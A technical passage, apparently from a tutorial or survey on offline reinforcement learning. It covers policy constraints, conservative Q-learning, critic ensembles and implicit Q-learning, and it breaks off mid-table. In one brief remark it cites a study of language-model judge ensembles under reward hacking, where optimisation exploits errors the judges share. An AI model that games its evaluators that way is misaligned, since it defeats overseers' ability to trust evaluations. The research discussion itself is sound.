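Wu and colleagues also found that BEAR's penalty weight kept rising during training because the policy almost never stayed within the limit. In effect, BEAR was applying a large penalty, and a fixed weight did slightly better. KL looked worse than MMD when it reused hyperparameters tuned for MMD, but the difference vanished when each was tuned separately. They suspected that their datasets varied more in the states visited than in the actions taken in any one state, and expected matching the support to matter more on other datasets.

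### One added term

If the exact measure of distance matters little, the simplest one may be enough. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, started from TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses the lower of two critics' estimates in its targets. They changed the actor's objective to maximise the average over the dataset of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action. They also rescaled each state feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and made no other changes. The result is TD3+BC, where BC stands for behavioural cloning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches it as a simple and strong baseline.

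The weight λ needs care because the squared distance is at most 4 per action dimension when actions run from −1 to 1, while Q-values depend on the size of the rewards. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

λ = α / (average of |Q(s, a)|)

with α = 2.5. If Q-values average 250, λ is 0.01. Multiplying every reward by 10 reduces λ to 0.001 and leaves the balance unchanged. A larger α gives more weight to the critic and so loosens the constraint.

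Across 15 locomotion datasets, TD3+BC reached a total score of 979, against 975 for Fisher-BRC, the strongest competitor, and 595 for behavior cloning. It trained in 39 minutes, while the competitors took between two and just over four hours. This is partly because the elaborate methods owed much of their performance to implementation details. When Fujimoto and Gu removed those details from Fisher-BRC and CQL, scores fell sharply on many tasks. TD3+BC does need its behavior cloning term, since TD3 alone failed on everything except some of the random datasets.

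Such a penalty does not guarantee stable values. In the earlier self-loop example, where the only recorded action is 1 and the critic is a line through zero, the TD3+BC actor would choose 1 + α/2 without a limit on actions. With α = 2.5, it chooses the maximum action, 1.05, and the values still diverge. They converge only if α is below about 0.02. Real datasets usually contain a range of actions, which gives the critic some information about the slope, but *BRAC+* (2021) proves under mild assumptions that Q-values can diverge even when the policy update includes such a penalty. To address this, it adds a gradient penalty to the critic's training.

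Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built ReBRAC by adding several features of newer algorithms to TD3+BC. It has separate penalties for the actor and the critic, layer normalisation in the critic and three hidden layers where TD3+BC has two. It also uses larger training batches for locomotion and raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for AntMaze. The critic's penalty compares the actor's next action with the next action in the recorded trajectory. The researchers then removed one feature at a time:

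| Version | Average over all tasks | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReBRAC | 72.2 | 75.3 |
| No actor penalty | 11.4 | 0.1 |
| No layer normalisation | 38.0 | 0.0 |
| Two hidden layers | 61.9 | 18.1 |
| γ = 0.99 on AntMaze | – | 21.0 |
| No critic penalty | 71.5 | 72.2 |
| Same weight for both penalties | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| TD3+BC with a tuned weight | 58.3 | 27.9 |

The actor penalty matters most, and the critic penalty and the separate weights add almost nothing. Most of the gain over TD3+BC therefore comes from the network and the discount factor, which only work well in combination. No single feature added to TD3+BC raised its average above 61.9, and larger batches alone reduced it to 7.9.

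### How much weight to give the critic

Fujimoto and Gu found almost no difference between α = 2 and α = 3, but scores on some tasks began to fall at α = 1, where the policy imitates too much, and at α = 4, where it relies on the critic too much. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) tested a much wider range in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* and found that scores can fall steeply. They used nine D4RL locomotion tasks and 18 values of T (half of α) from 0.05 to 40. The usual TD3+BC setting corresponds to T = 1.25.

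Their own method improves the policy in several smaller steps. The first actor stays close to the dataset's actions, as in TD3+BC, but gives the critic only a fraction of the total weight. Each later actor stays close to the one before it, and the agent deploys the last. In principle this can reach policies that a single step cannot. For example, when minimising ½(x² + 2y²) from (1, 1) with a penalty on the squared distance moved, two steps of size 1 reach (1/4, 1/9). A single step large enough to bring x to 1/4 leaves y at 1/7.

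| Mean score | T up to 1.5 | T from 1.5 to 10 | T from 10 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC, one step | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 |
| Two steps | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 |
| Three steps | 68.7 | 71.2 | 33.2 |
| Four steps | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 |

In the upper two ranges combined, TD3+BC scored below 20 in 54% of task and weight combinations, and the four-step version did so in 25%. Choi and colleagues chose the boundaries between ranges after seeing the scores.

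The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because the first of the four actors is TD3+BC at a quarter of the listed weight. Only this actor supplies actions for the Bellman targets. In the middle range it averaged about 70, compared with 41.9 for TD3+BC at the listed weight. The three later actors added about 9 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 24. Most of the gap in that range therefore comes from training the critic with a more cautious actor.

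Other controls gave mixed results. The average score was 0.7 points higher when all three later actors stayed close to the first instead of each staying close to its predecessor. Re-centring on the predecessor gained 25 points on Hopper medium but lost 33 on HalfCheetah expert. In another test, the researchers chose each method's best weight on two robots and applied it to the third. Four steps averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC averaged 74.8, with a clear gain on Hopper, a small one on Walker2d and a loss on HalfCheetah. Taking several steps reduces the harm from a badly chosen weight, but its advantage at a well-chosen weight is small and depends on the robot.

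### Uneven and poor data

A single constraint weight for all states can fail when the behaviour policy is consistent in some states and erratic in others. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers, who nearly all stop at a red light but merge onto a motorway in very different ways. The paper tests this in a small maze where the recorded behaviour was purposeful in narrow corridors and close to random in wide rooms. Two standard algorithms copied the random movements and got stuck in the rooms when the constraint was strong, and hit the corridor walls when it was weak.

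Singh and colleagues proved that when the policy's departure from the data varies greatly between states, a distribution constraint may allow only limited safe improvement, even with the best possible weight. Their alternative, which changes the penalty in CQL to approximate a support constraint, reached the goal in 80% of attempts. On four new AntMaze datasets with uneven behaviour, it clearly beat CQL on two (73 against 55 and 53 against 42), roughly tied on one and lost on the other. BEAR, supposedly a support method, scored 0 on all four, although the researchers reused hyperparameters from the standard tasks. The standard AntMaze datasets are much less uneven by Singh and colleagues' measure. That may be why Wu and colleagues, who also used data from simulated robots, saw no benefit from matching support.

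The squared penalty in TD3+BC has a further problem with mixed data. Choi and colleagues show that, averaged over the dataset, it equals the squared distance from the policy's action to the mean recorded action in each state, plus a constant that the policy cannot affect. If half the recorded drivers steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1), the penalty is smallest at 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. BCQ's generative model can produce either turn, so BCQ does not have to choose the average.

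Poor data causes trouble even without such a fork. If the behaviour policy picks motor commands uniformly between −1 and 1, the average is 0, and the penalty pulls the robot towards not moving. Averaged over the three robots, TD3+BC scored 74 to cloning's 26 on medium data, but only 33 to 21 on medium-replay data and 8 to 4 on random data. Yet Kumar and colleagues found that TD3 without a constraint often did well on random data.

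## Learning deliberately low values: conservative Q-learning and ensembles

Policy constraints leave inflated estimates in the critic. The alternative is to train the critic to give low values to actions with little support in the data, so that the actor can simply choose the action with the highest value. Researchers call this deliberate underestimation pessimism.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the critic's loss. Ensemble methods train several critics and use a low estimate from the group, because the estimates are expected to differ most where data is missing.

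### The conservative loss

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add one term to the usual squared error:

loss = α × [average Q over actions from μ − average Q over recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − y(s, a))²

Here y is the Bellman target, α sets the strength of the penalty, and μ is a distribution over actions that gives more weight to those with high estimated values. The penalty lowers the values of actions sampled from μ and raises the values of recorded actions.

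For a table of values, the effect has an exact form. Let β(a) be the frequency with which the behaviour policy takes action a in some state. The part of the loss that contains Q(a) is

α [μ(a) − β(a)] Q(a) + ½ β(a) [Q(a) − y(a)]²

Its derivative is zero when α [μ(a) − β(a)] + β(a) [Q(a) − y(a)] = 0, and dividing by β(a) gives

Q(a) = y(a) − α [μ(a)/β(a) − 1]

An action's value therefore ends up below its target if μ picks the action more often than the behaviour policy does, and above the target if μ picks it less often. Suppose a state has two actions, and μ prefers the rare one:

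| | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy β | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Penalised distribution μ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Change in Q | +0.89α | −8α |

The average change under μ is 0.1 × 0.89α − 0.9 × 8α, or about −7.1α. Under the behaviour policy, the average change is exactly zero.

For any μ and β, the average change under μ is −α times the sum over actions of (μ − β)²/β, which is never positive. So if μ is the policy being evaluated and the targets are exact, the policy's estimated value never exceeds its true value, even though the common action's estimate is too high. Kumar and colleagues accept this weaker guarantee because actor-critic methods use the policy's average value, rather than any single Q-value, in the Bellman targets.

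They also analysed a stricter version that lowers values under μ without raising those of recorded actions. It gives a lower bound on every individual Q-value, but in the example it subtracts 8.1α from the policy's value, compared with 7.1α for the full loss. On Hopper medium data the stricter version earned an average return of 1,028, against 1,866 for the full loss, although the two were almost equal on medium-expert data.

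The underestimation accumulates because each target includes the lowered value of the next state. If every state were like the one in the example and γ were 0.99, the policy's value would be about 711α too low.

The derivation assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action a nonzero probability. If β(a) is 0, the squared error does not constrain Q(a), and the penalty lowers it without limit. A neural network avoids this only to the extent that similar actions share weights. With a finite dataset, α must also be large enough to outweigh errors from random outcomes, and the required α shrinks as a state is visited more often.

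### Finding the actions to lower

Setting μ to the learned policy would mean evaluating each new policy in full before improving it. Kumar and colleagues instead let μ be the distribution that maximises the average Q-value plus its own entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q), and the loss becomes

loss = α × average over states of [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q over recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − y(s, a))²

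where the sum runs over all actions. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. In the earlier example with three actions, all worth 10, the critic's estimates were 10 for the recorded action and 7 and 13 for the other two. Their log-sum-exp is 13.05. About 95% of the downward push falls on the action rated 13 and about 5% on the recorded action, which also receives the whole upward push. The penalty can thus lower an overrated action without a model of the behaviour policy, which BCQ and BEAR need.

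With continuous actions the sum becomes an integral. The published implementation estimates it from ten random actions and ten actions from the current policy, weighting each according to how likely it was to be drawn. These weights vary greatly when there are many action dimensions, such as the 24 of the simulated robot hand. A variant that replaces the uniform reference distribution with the previous policy trained more stably on the hand and scored 55.8 on human demonstrations of pen manipulation, compared with 37.5 for the log-sum-exp version. But in the medium AntMaze mazes the variant scored about 5, while the log-sum-exp version scored between 54 and 61.

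### The strength of the penalty

When α is small, overestimates remain, and when it is large, the penalty outweighs the rewards. For Atari games, Kumar and colleagues fixed α at 4 with 1% of an agent's recorded experience, 1 with 10%, and 0.5 with the first 20%. The theory likewise requires a larger penalty when there is less data.

For the simulated robots, the algorithm adjusts α during training. It raises α when the gap between the log-sum-exp and the average value of recorded actions exceeds a threshold τ, and lowers it towards 0 otherwise. Compared with fixing α at 5, this raised the success rate from 21% to 53% on one medium maze, from 2% to 15% on one large maze, and from 5% to 14% on the other.

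This moves the sensitivity from α to τ. With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the Q-values fell to around minus one million. With τ = 10, the values on human demonstrations sometimes diverged above one million, while τ = 5 kept them low. Kumar and colleagues chose τ by looking at the predicted values on the dataset, without running the policies. This method can rule out a setting whose values diverge, but it does not show which of two stable settings yields the better policy.

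### Results and reruns

Kumar and colleagues checked the bound by comparing each critic's prediction of its policy's value with the policy's actual return. The table gives prediction minus actual return for three Hopper datasets. BEAR is the support-based policy constraint from the previous section, and the last two columns use the lowest estimate from several critics with no other safeguard.

| Hopper dataset | CQL | BEAR | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
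|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | 66 | 3.7 million | 24,000 |
| Medium-replay | −11 | 1,399 | 15 million | 2,500 |
| Medium | −7 | 4 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

Only CQL underestimated values on all three datasets. BEAR's critic also developed a fault that policy constraints don't correct. On Hopper expert data, its highest value among several random actions exceeded its value for the recorded action, and the gap grew during training until the policy's performance deteriorated.

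CQL became the standard comparison for several years because of its benchmark scores. On data from a single policy, it roughly matched the best earlier methods. On mixtures of random and expert data, it scored 92, 91 and 110 on the three robots, while the best scores among the other methods were 53, 3 and 11. It was also the only method in the comparison to score above 0 on the two large mazes, where it scored 16 and 15.

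Others had trouble reproducing some of CQL's published results. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, could not fully reproduce the robot-hand scores. Their rerun scored 35 on the human pen data, compared with the published 56. On Walker2d medium-replay, their rerun scored 77, well above the original 33. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, could not reproduce the AntMaze results despite extensive tuning, so they quoted the published numbers. A later method's margin over CQL can therefore depend heavily on which CQL score it is compared with.

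CQL can also underestimate values too much. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) addresses this by replacing CQL's one-step targets with multi-step ones, which use several rewards from a recorded trajectory before relying on the critic's estimate. The resulting values are closer to those of the behaviour policy, so the critic needs less added pessimism. The method consistently outperformed single-step methods on D4RL.

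### The lowest of many critics

CQL's penalty depends on how often the behaviour policy takes an action relative to μ, not on whether the critic could predict the action's value from similar ones. If an action is absent from the dataset but lies between two well-recorded actions, the critic's estimate of its value may be fairly reliable, yet the penalty still discourages the policy from choosing it.

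An and colleagues measured reliability with a technique that many algorithms already used in a small way. TD3 and SAC train two critics and use the lower estimate in the Bellman target. An and colleagues increased the number from 2 to N and made no other change to SAC. In the resulting algorithm, SAC-N, every critic trains towards the same target,

r + γ × min over j of Q_j(s′, a′)

plus SAC's usual entropy term, and the actor maximises the lowest of the N estimates.

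The critics start from different random weights. Training pulls their estimates towards the same targets for recorded state-action pairs, so they end up close together there. For an unseen action no target does this directly, and much of the initial difference can remain. The spread is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, as distinct from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. Taking the minimum turns the spread into a penalty. If the critics' errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the expected minimum lies this far below the mean:

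| Number of critics | 2 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.56σ | 1.54σ | 2.25σ | 3.04σ |

If σ is 1 for a recorded action and 20 for an unseen one, ten critics subtract about 1.5 from the first action's value and 31 from the second's, while 500 critics subtract about 3 and 61. Using fifty times as many critics only roughly doubles the gap between the penalties for recorded and unseen actions.

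An and colleagues found this pattern during training on HalfCheetah medium data. With ten critics, both the spread and the penalty were larger for uniformly random actions than for the behaviour policy's actions throughout the run, and the difference grew with N. Their scores on D4RL, averaged here over the three robots, were far above those of their own CQL rerun on most kinds of data:

| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | SAC, 2 critics | CQL rerun | SAC-N | EDAC |
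|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.4 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 27.0 | 23.4 |
| Medium | 56.1 | 18.6 | 62.8 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Medium-replay | 24.8 | 2.6 | 69.5 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Medium-expert | 62.7 | 10.3 | 100.3 | 111.3 | 110.6 |
| Expert | 102.7 | 0.2 | 104.4 | 107.6 | 110.7 |

The gains were largest on random and medium data, where a policy can improve most by departing from the recorded behaviour. The last column gives results for a refinement of SAC-N that needs fewer critics.

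SAC-N needed five or fewer critics on replay data, which contains many different actions, but 200 to 500 on some Hopper datasets. This fits measurements by Kumar and colleagues, in which the lowest of 20 critics still overestimated the policy's value on Hopper medium data by 885,000.

### Making the critics differ

The slow growth of the penalty only partly explains the need for hundreds of critics. An and colleagues traced the rest to critics whose estimates change in similar ways as actions move away from the data. Suppose all the critics agree on the value of a recorded action, and the policy moves a small distance k away from it in some direction. Each estimate changes by k times that critic's slope in that direction, so the variance of the estimates is k² times the variance of the slopes. If the slopes agree in even one direction, the ensemble applies almost no penalty for moving that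 way.

For example, suppose a robot with two motors is trained using ten critics. As the first motor's command increases, the critics' estimates change at very different rates, so the lowest estimate falls quickly. As the second motor's command increases, all ten estimates rise at about 5 per unit. Increasing the second command by 0.1 therefore raises even the lowest estimate by about 0.5, and the actor moves away from the data in that direction. A larger ensemble is more likely to include a critic whose estimate falls as the second command increases.

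EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) trains for this difference directly. It adds a term to the critics' loss that measures how aligned each pair of critics' gradients with respect to the action are at recorded actions. Ideally, training would increase the variance in the direction where it is smallest, but this takes a lot of computation. EDAC instead increases the total variance over all directions, which takes less computation but does not guarantee that the smallest variance increases.

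On the Hopper tasks, EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics. On the most demanding of them, 1,000 training steps took 31 seconds with EDAC, 44 with SAC-N using 500 critics, and 38 with CQL. EDAC used 1.8 GB of memory, compared with 5.1 GB for SAC-N. Diversity among the critics also helped on the human pen demonstrations, a dataset of only 5,000 transitions, where SAC-N scored 9.5 and EDAC 52.1. On most of the other robot-hand datasets, every method scored close to 0.

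Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a shared network in place of separate critics for this reason. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three earlier designs of this kind, including one network with many outputs. These were competitive with separate networks on the walking robots but failed on AntMaze for most hyperparameter choices. Training with 64 separate networks, however, ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one.

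### Penalising the spread directly

The minimum ties the strength of pessimism to the number of critics. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by subtracting a multiple of the critics' standard deviation U. In their algorithm, PBRL, critic k trains on recorded transitions towards

r + γ [Q_k(s′, a′) − c × U(s′, a′)]

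where c is a weight. They found that this alone did not control the values of unseen actions. PBRL therefore also samples actions from the current policy in recorded states and trains each critic towards its own estimate there minus a second multiple of U, with a floor of 0. Near the data U is small and the estimate hardly moves, while far from it repeated updates push the estimate down. The second multiple starts large, because early estimates of both value and uncertainty are poor, and shrinks as training goes on.

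Like CQL, PBRL lowers the values of actions that the policy proposes, but it lowers them more when the critics disagree more. Bai and colleagues justify this by analysing environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In these environments, the critics' standard deviation estimates the penalty required by the theory of pessimism, and this penalty shrinks as similar data accumulates. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks. Penalising large weights is enough to control extrapolation in the linear theory, but it was not enough in their experiments.

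### Separate or shared targets

Ghasemipour and colleagues object to the shared target in SAC-N and similar methods because a pessimistic target can produce optimistic estimates when the critic extrapolates. Suppose each critic is a straight line, and the dataset contains actions 0 and 1 in some state, both worth 10. The line through them also gives 10 for action 2. If the state reached by action 0 is uncertain, the shared target for that action might drop by 3. Every critic then fits 7 at action 0 and 10 at action 1, and so predicts 13 for action 2. Since all the critics predict 13, their spread is zero, and subtracting it afterwards changes nothing.

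With independent targets, each critic bootstraps from its own estimates, and the algorithm subtracts the spread only at the end. The critics' targets for action 0 then average 10 with a standard deviation of 3. Their predictions for action 2 have the same average and standard deviation, so subtracting one standard deviation gives 7.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proved the general version for infinitely wide networks. With independent targets, the final penalty is a standard deviation, so it cannot be negative. With shared targets, the algorithm computes standard deviations and then passes them through the network's extrapolation, which can reverse their sign. In 221 of the 1,000 small random problems they simulated with linear critics, the penalty became a bonus for at least one state-action pair. The problems had only 25 transitions and 60 input dimensions, so this frequency does not carry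 over to real datasets.

Their algorithm, MSG, trains each critic on its own targets, and its actor maximises the mean estimate minus 4 or 8 standard deviations. It can also add a CQL-style penalty. The table shows AntMaze scores averaged over the two datasets for each maze size. Implicit Q-learning never evaluates unseen actions in its targets.

| Mazes | CQL, as published | Implicit Q-learning | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
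|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 57.5 | 70.6 | 83.0 | 89.1 |
| Large | 15.4 | 43.6 | 52.5 | 72.0 |

Versions that shared a pessimistic target, either the minimum or the mean minus the standard deviation, failed completely on these mazes with both 4 and 64 critics. Their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. The MSG scores are somewhat flattering because they use the best of eight combinations of the two penalty weights for each maze.

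The evidence for independent targets is mixed on the walking robots. With 4 critics, sharing the minimum worked as well as independent targets, but with 64 its performance dropped on 7 of 12 datasets. Yet An and colleagues obtained excellent scores on the same robots with a shared minimum and up to 500 critics, so the flaw does not always matter. They did not test AntMaze, where the reward comes only at the goal and value estimates must propagate through many updates. Shared targets are still used, for example in *GEM* (2026), which trains all its critics on one target and takes their minimum when it computes values.

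Comparing these methods by their published scores is risky because the published versions differ in implementation details and in how much undocumented online tuning they received. For this reason, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, rewrote many offline algorithms in consistent code. They concluded that no method is strong on every dataset. They also found that most of the methods they considered had results only for the walking robots and the robot hand, the two groups of tasks that An and colleagues used.

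### When the critics agree and are wrong

An ensemble penalises only disagreement, so it does not protect against an error that all its critics share. The earlier self-loop example, with its one recorded action of 1 and a limit of 1.05, is an extreme case. Each critic is a line through zero, so fitting the same target at action 1 gives them all the same slope, and 500 critics become identical after one update. Their minimum then equals their average, and the values diverge exactly as they do with a single critic.

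Giving each critic an intercept as well as a slope only delays this. If both weights start as standard normal random numbers and are trained by gradient descent, the differences between the critics' slopes stay the same size, but every slope also contains half of the current value estimate, which all the critics share and which keeps growing. Suppose the estimate for action 1 starts at 0. The lowest of 500 slopes is then about −2, so the lowest estimate decreases for actions beyond the recorded one, and the policy stays at the recorded action. After five updates the estimate has passed 4.3, even the lowest slope is positive, and the policy moves to 1.05.

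Larger networks can extrapolate in more ways, but critics with the same architecture, data and training procedure still tend to extrapolate alike. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes the same limit for ensembles of models that judge language model outputs, where optimisation can exploit errors the judges share.

 According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), adding judges with correlated errors brings more votes without a matching gain in information.

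Narrow data makes shared errors more likely. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG sometimes needed its CQL-style penalty on expert datasets, which contain no examples of worse actions, and on Hopper and Walker2d, where small deviations can have large consequences. On the two large mazes, where the data is more varied, the best setting used little or no penalty.

Critics can also agree on the wrong value for a recorded action. In the earlier example of an action that succeeded by luck in three of its four recorded attempts, every critic learns about the same inflated value, so the ensemble applies almost no penalty even though four attempts are weak evidence.

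More data does not help if the behaviour policy consistently avoids some actions. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a machine that wears out over ten stages. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even a very long log contains little data on running it in the late stages. They also criticise SAC-N for needing large ensembles, for mixing epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty, and for taking the minimum of the critics' values separately for each action. Suppose one critic values two actions at 10 and 4, and another values them at 4 and 10. Both minimums are 4, so a policy that chooses each action half the time appears to be worth 4, although both critics value it at 7.

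Their method, ERSAC, replaces the separate minimums with a set of plausible combinations of values for all the actions in a state, and evaluates the policy against the worst combination in the set. SAC-N is the special case in which the set is a box, so each action can independently take any value between the critics' lowest and highest. In their tests, which used discrete actions, ERSAC was more robust than ensemble methods. Training towards a shared target still tends to erase the uncertainty that the set is meant to represent, because the loss is smallest when all the plausible values collapse to a single number. Chenreddy and Delage therefore recommend safeguards such as early stopping.

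Even where disagreement does track missing data, its scale depends on the task, so a penalty weight that works on one robot may be too weak or too strong on another, as *UNIQ* (2026) points out. *UNIQ* rescales the disagreement with conformal calibration, which sets the width of an uncertainty interval from observed prediction errors.

A prediction higher than almost any return in the data is another warning sign, and it does not rely on disagreement. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* also measured how much probability the critics gave to returns above the dataset's 95th percentile. Across the six distances from the data, this probability had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the prediction error, slightly lower than the correlation for disagreement. Such a check could catch the self-loop, where the values eventually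 exceed any possible return, but it would miss the action with three lucky outcomes, because its estimate stays within the range of recorded returns.

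## Learning values only from actions in the dataset

A pessimistic critic still estimates values for actions that are not in the dataset. In-sample learning avoids this by training the critic on targets that use only recorded actions. The simplest is the SARSA target, r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action recorded in s′. This keeps extrapolated values out of the target, but the critic learns the value of the behaviour policy, which is usually not the policy people want to deploy.

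### Improving the policy once

In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) trained a critic this way and improved the policy against it only once. That step still needs a constraint, because the critic's values for unfamiliar actions remain unreliable. One version picked the highest-valued of several actions sampled from a clone of the behaviour policy, another used a KL penalty, and a third cloned the recorded actions with more weight on the better ones.

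To test whether further improvement helps, they ran the KL version in three ways with the same code. The first improved the policy only once. The second alternated full critic training with policy improvement several times, and the third was an ordinary actor-critic, which updates both networks a little at a time. They tried six penalty settings for each way. The table averages the scores over the three walking and running robots.

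| Dataset | One step | Several steps | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Medium-expert | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain the failures of repeated improvement by treating the critic's errors as extra rewards attached to particular states and actions. Each improvement step moves the policy towards the positive errors, and evaluating the new policy on the same data repeats those errors and spreads them to earlier states. On HalfCheetah medium data, the critics from training overestimated the policy's value, while critics trained from scratch on separate data did not. However, the separate critics became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data, so distribution shift causes part of the error even when evaluation doesn't reuse the data.

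The one-step method was also less sensitive to the penalty weight. *A Connection between One-Step Regularization and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a theoretical reason for its good scores. It proves that one-step learning gives the same policy as a repeated method with a penalised critic if the critic uses a cross-entropy loss and the penalty has one particular strength.

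Gulcehre and colleagues applied the same idea to Atari games, where the agent can compare all the actions directly. Their agent learns the behaviour policy's values and chooses the highest-valued action only at deployment. It can still choose an action whose value is overestimated, so they add a loss that pushes the values of unrecorded actions below those of recorded ones, especially in successful episodes.

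A single policy improvement cannot account for better choices in later states. Suppose action A ends the episode with a reward of 2, while action B leads to a state M. In M, the behaviour policy takes an action worth 10 only 10% of the time and otherwise takes one worth 0. SARSA values M at 1, so with γ = 0.9 it values B at 0.9, and the improved policy chooses A and never reaches M. Because the improved policy would choose the good action in M, a second round of evaluation would value M at 10 and B at 9.

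This matters most when the data contains few good trajectories. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) used a small U-shaped maze and a dataset of one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The one-step values were close to zero far from the goal, and the resulting policy was poor. On the four medium and large AntMaze datasets, one-step learning never scored above 0.3.

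### Implicit Q-learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the method that Kostrikov and colleagues proposed, improves values repeatedly but still evaluates only recorded actions. It trains a second network, V(s), to estimate the value of the better recorded actions in each state. The two losses are:

V loss = average over recorded (s, a) of L_τ(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q loss = average over recorded (s, a, r, s′) of (r + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a))²

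where L_τ(u) is τu² when u is positive and (1 − τ)u² when it is negative. With τ above 0.5, V pays more for being too low than for being too high, so it settles above the average. The number it settles on is called the τ-expectile.

Suppose the dataset contains two actions in a state, worth 0 and 10, and both are equally frequent. The loss for V is ½τ(10 − V)² + ½(1 − τ)V². Setting its derivative to zero gives

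τ(10 − V) = (1 − τ)V, so V = 10τ

At τ = 0.5, the estimate is the ordinary average, 5, and IQL is SARSA. At τ = 0.9, the estimate is 9. Kostrikov and colleagues proved that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of taking the best action in the support of the data, both in the current state and in every later one. *Value Forcing* (2026) reuses this theorem for a critic that models the whole distribution of returns.

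IQL needs two losses because a single expectile loss would overvalue actions that sometimes lead to good states by chance. The earlier action that led with equal probability to a state worth 10 or to one worth 0 had a true value of 4.5. If IQL applied L_τ directly to the SARSA targets, which are 9 and 0, it would value this action at 8.1 when τ = 0.9. It would then prefer this action to one that always leads to a state worth 8 and so has a value of 7.2. IQL instead trains Q with an ordinary squared error, which averages over outcomes and gives 4.5. It uses the expectile loss only for V, where the targets are these averaged Q-values, so the expectile reflects differences between actions.

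The average is only as accurate as the data. In the earlier example, three successes in four attempts still make the action look too good, so the expectile favours it. *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that exact repeats of a state are rare in continuous control. Both networks therefore have to pool similar states. If Q fits single transitions too closely, each value reflects one chance outcome.

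Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.7 for the walking robots and 0.9 for the mazes, where larger values worked better. IQL scored between 40 and 71 on the four mazes where one-step learning failed. Across nine locomotion datasets, IQL totaled 692 and the one-step method 685, but this comparison is loose because the one-step method used a much larger network, with layers of 1,024 units instead of 256.

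### Copying the better actions

IQL learns values without a policy, so it needs a separate step to obtain one. This step is usually advantage-weighted regression (AWR), from *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019). The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much an action's estimated value exceeds the state's.

The derivation starts from a constrained problem: find the policy with the highest expected advantage whose KL divergence from the behaviour policy β stays below a limit. Solving it with a Lagrange multiplier gives

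π*(a|s) = β(a|s) × exp(η A(s, a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a tighter limit means a smaller η. This is the formula that the KL penalty produced earlier, with η in place of 1/c. The next step fits a network π to π* by minimising the KL divergence of π* from π, which is the sum over actions of π* log π* − π* log π. Only the second term depends on the network. Substituting the formula for π*, and dropping Z(s), leaves this objective:

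maximise the average over recorded (s, a) of exp(η A(s, a)) × log π(a|s)

Dropping Z(s) changes how much each state counts, but not the best distribution over actions within a state. The behaviour policy β also disappears, because actions sampled from the dataset already follow it. AWR therefore copies recorded actions, as behavioural cloning does, but gives better ones more weight.

If one action is worth 0 and another 10, the better action gets exp(10η) times the weight of the worse one. At η = 0.3 this is about 20 times, so the policy takes the better action 95% of the time if the two are equally common in the data. If the better action makes up 10% of the data, the policy takes it 69% of the time, and if it makes up 1%, only 17%. Raising η makes the policy choose the better action more often, but a few actions can then dominate training. Peng and colleagues cap the weights for this reason,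 and Kostrikov and colleagues set the cap at 100. Kostrikov and colleagues use η = 10 for the mazes, so every action with an advantage above about 0.46 gets the same weight.

### Rare actions and unfamiliar ones

Expectiles also depend on how often the good action appears. If it is worth 10, has frequency p, and the other action is worth 0, the same balancing condition gives V = 10τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)):

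| Frequency of the good action | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
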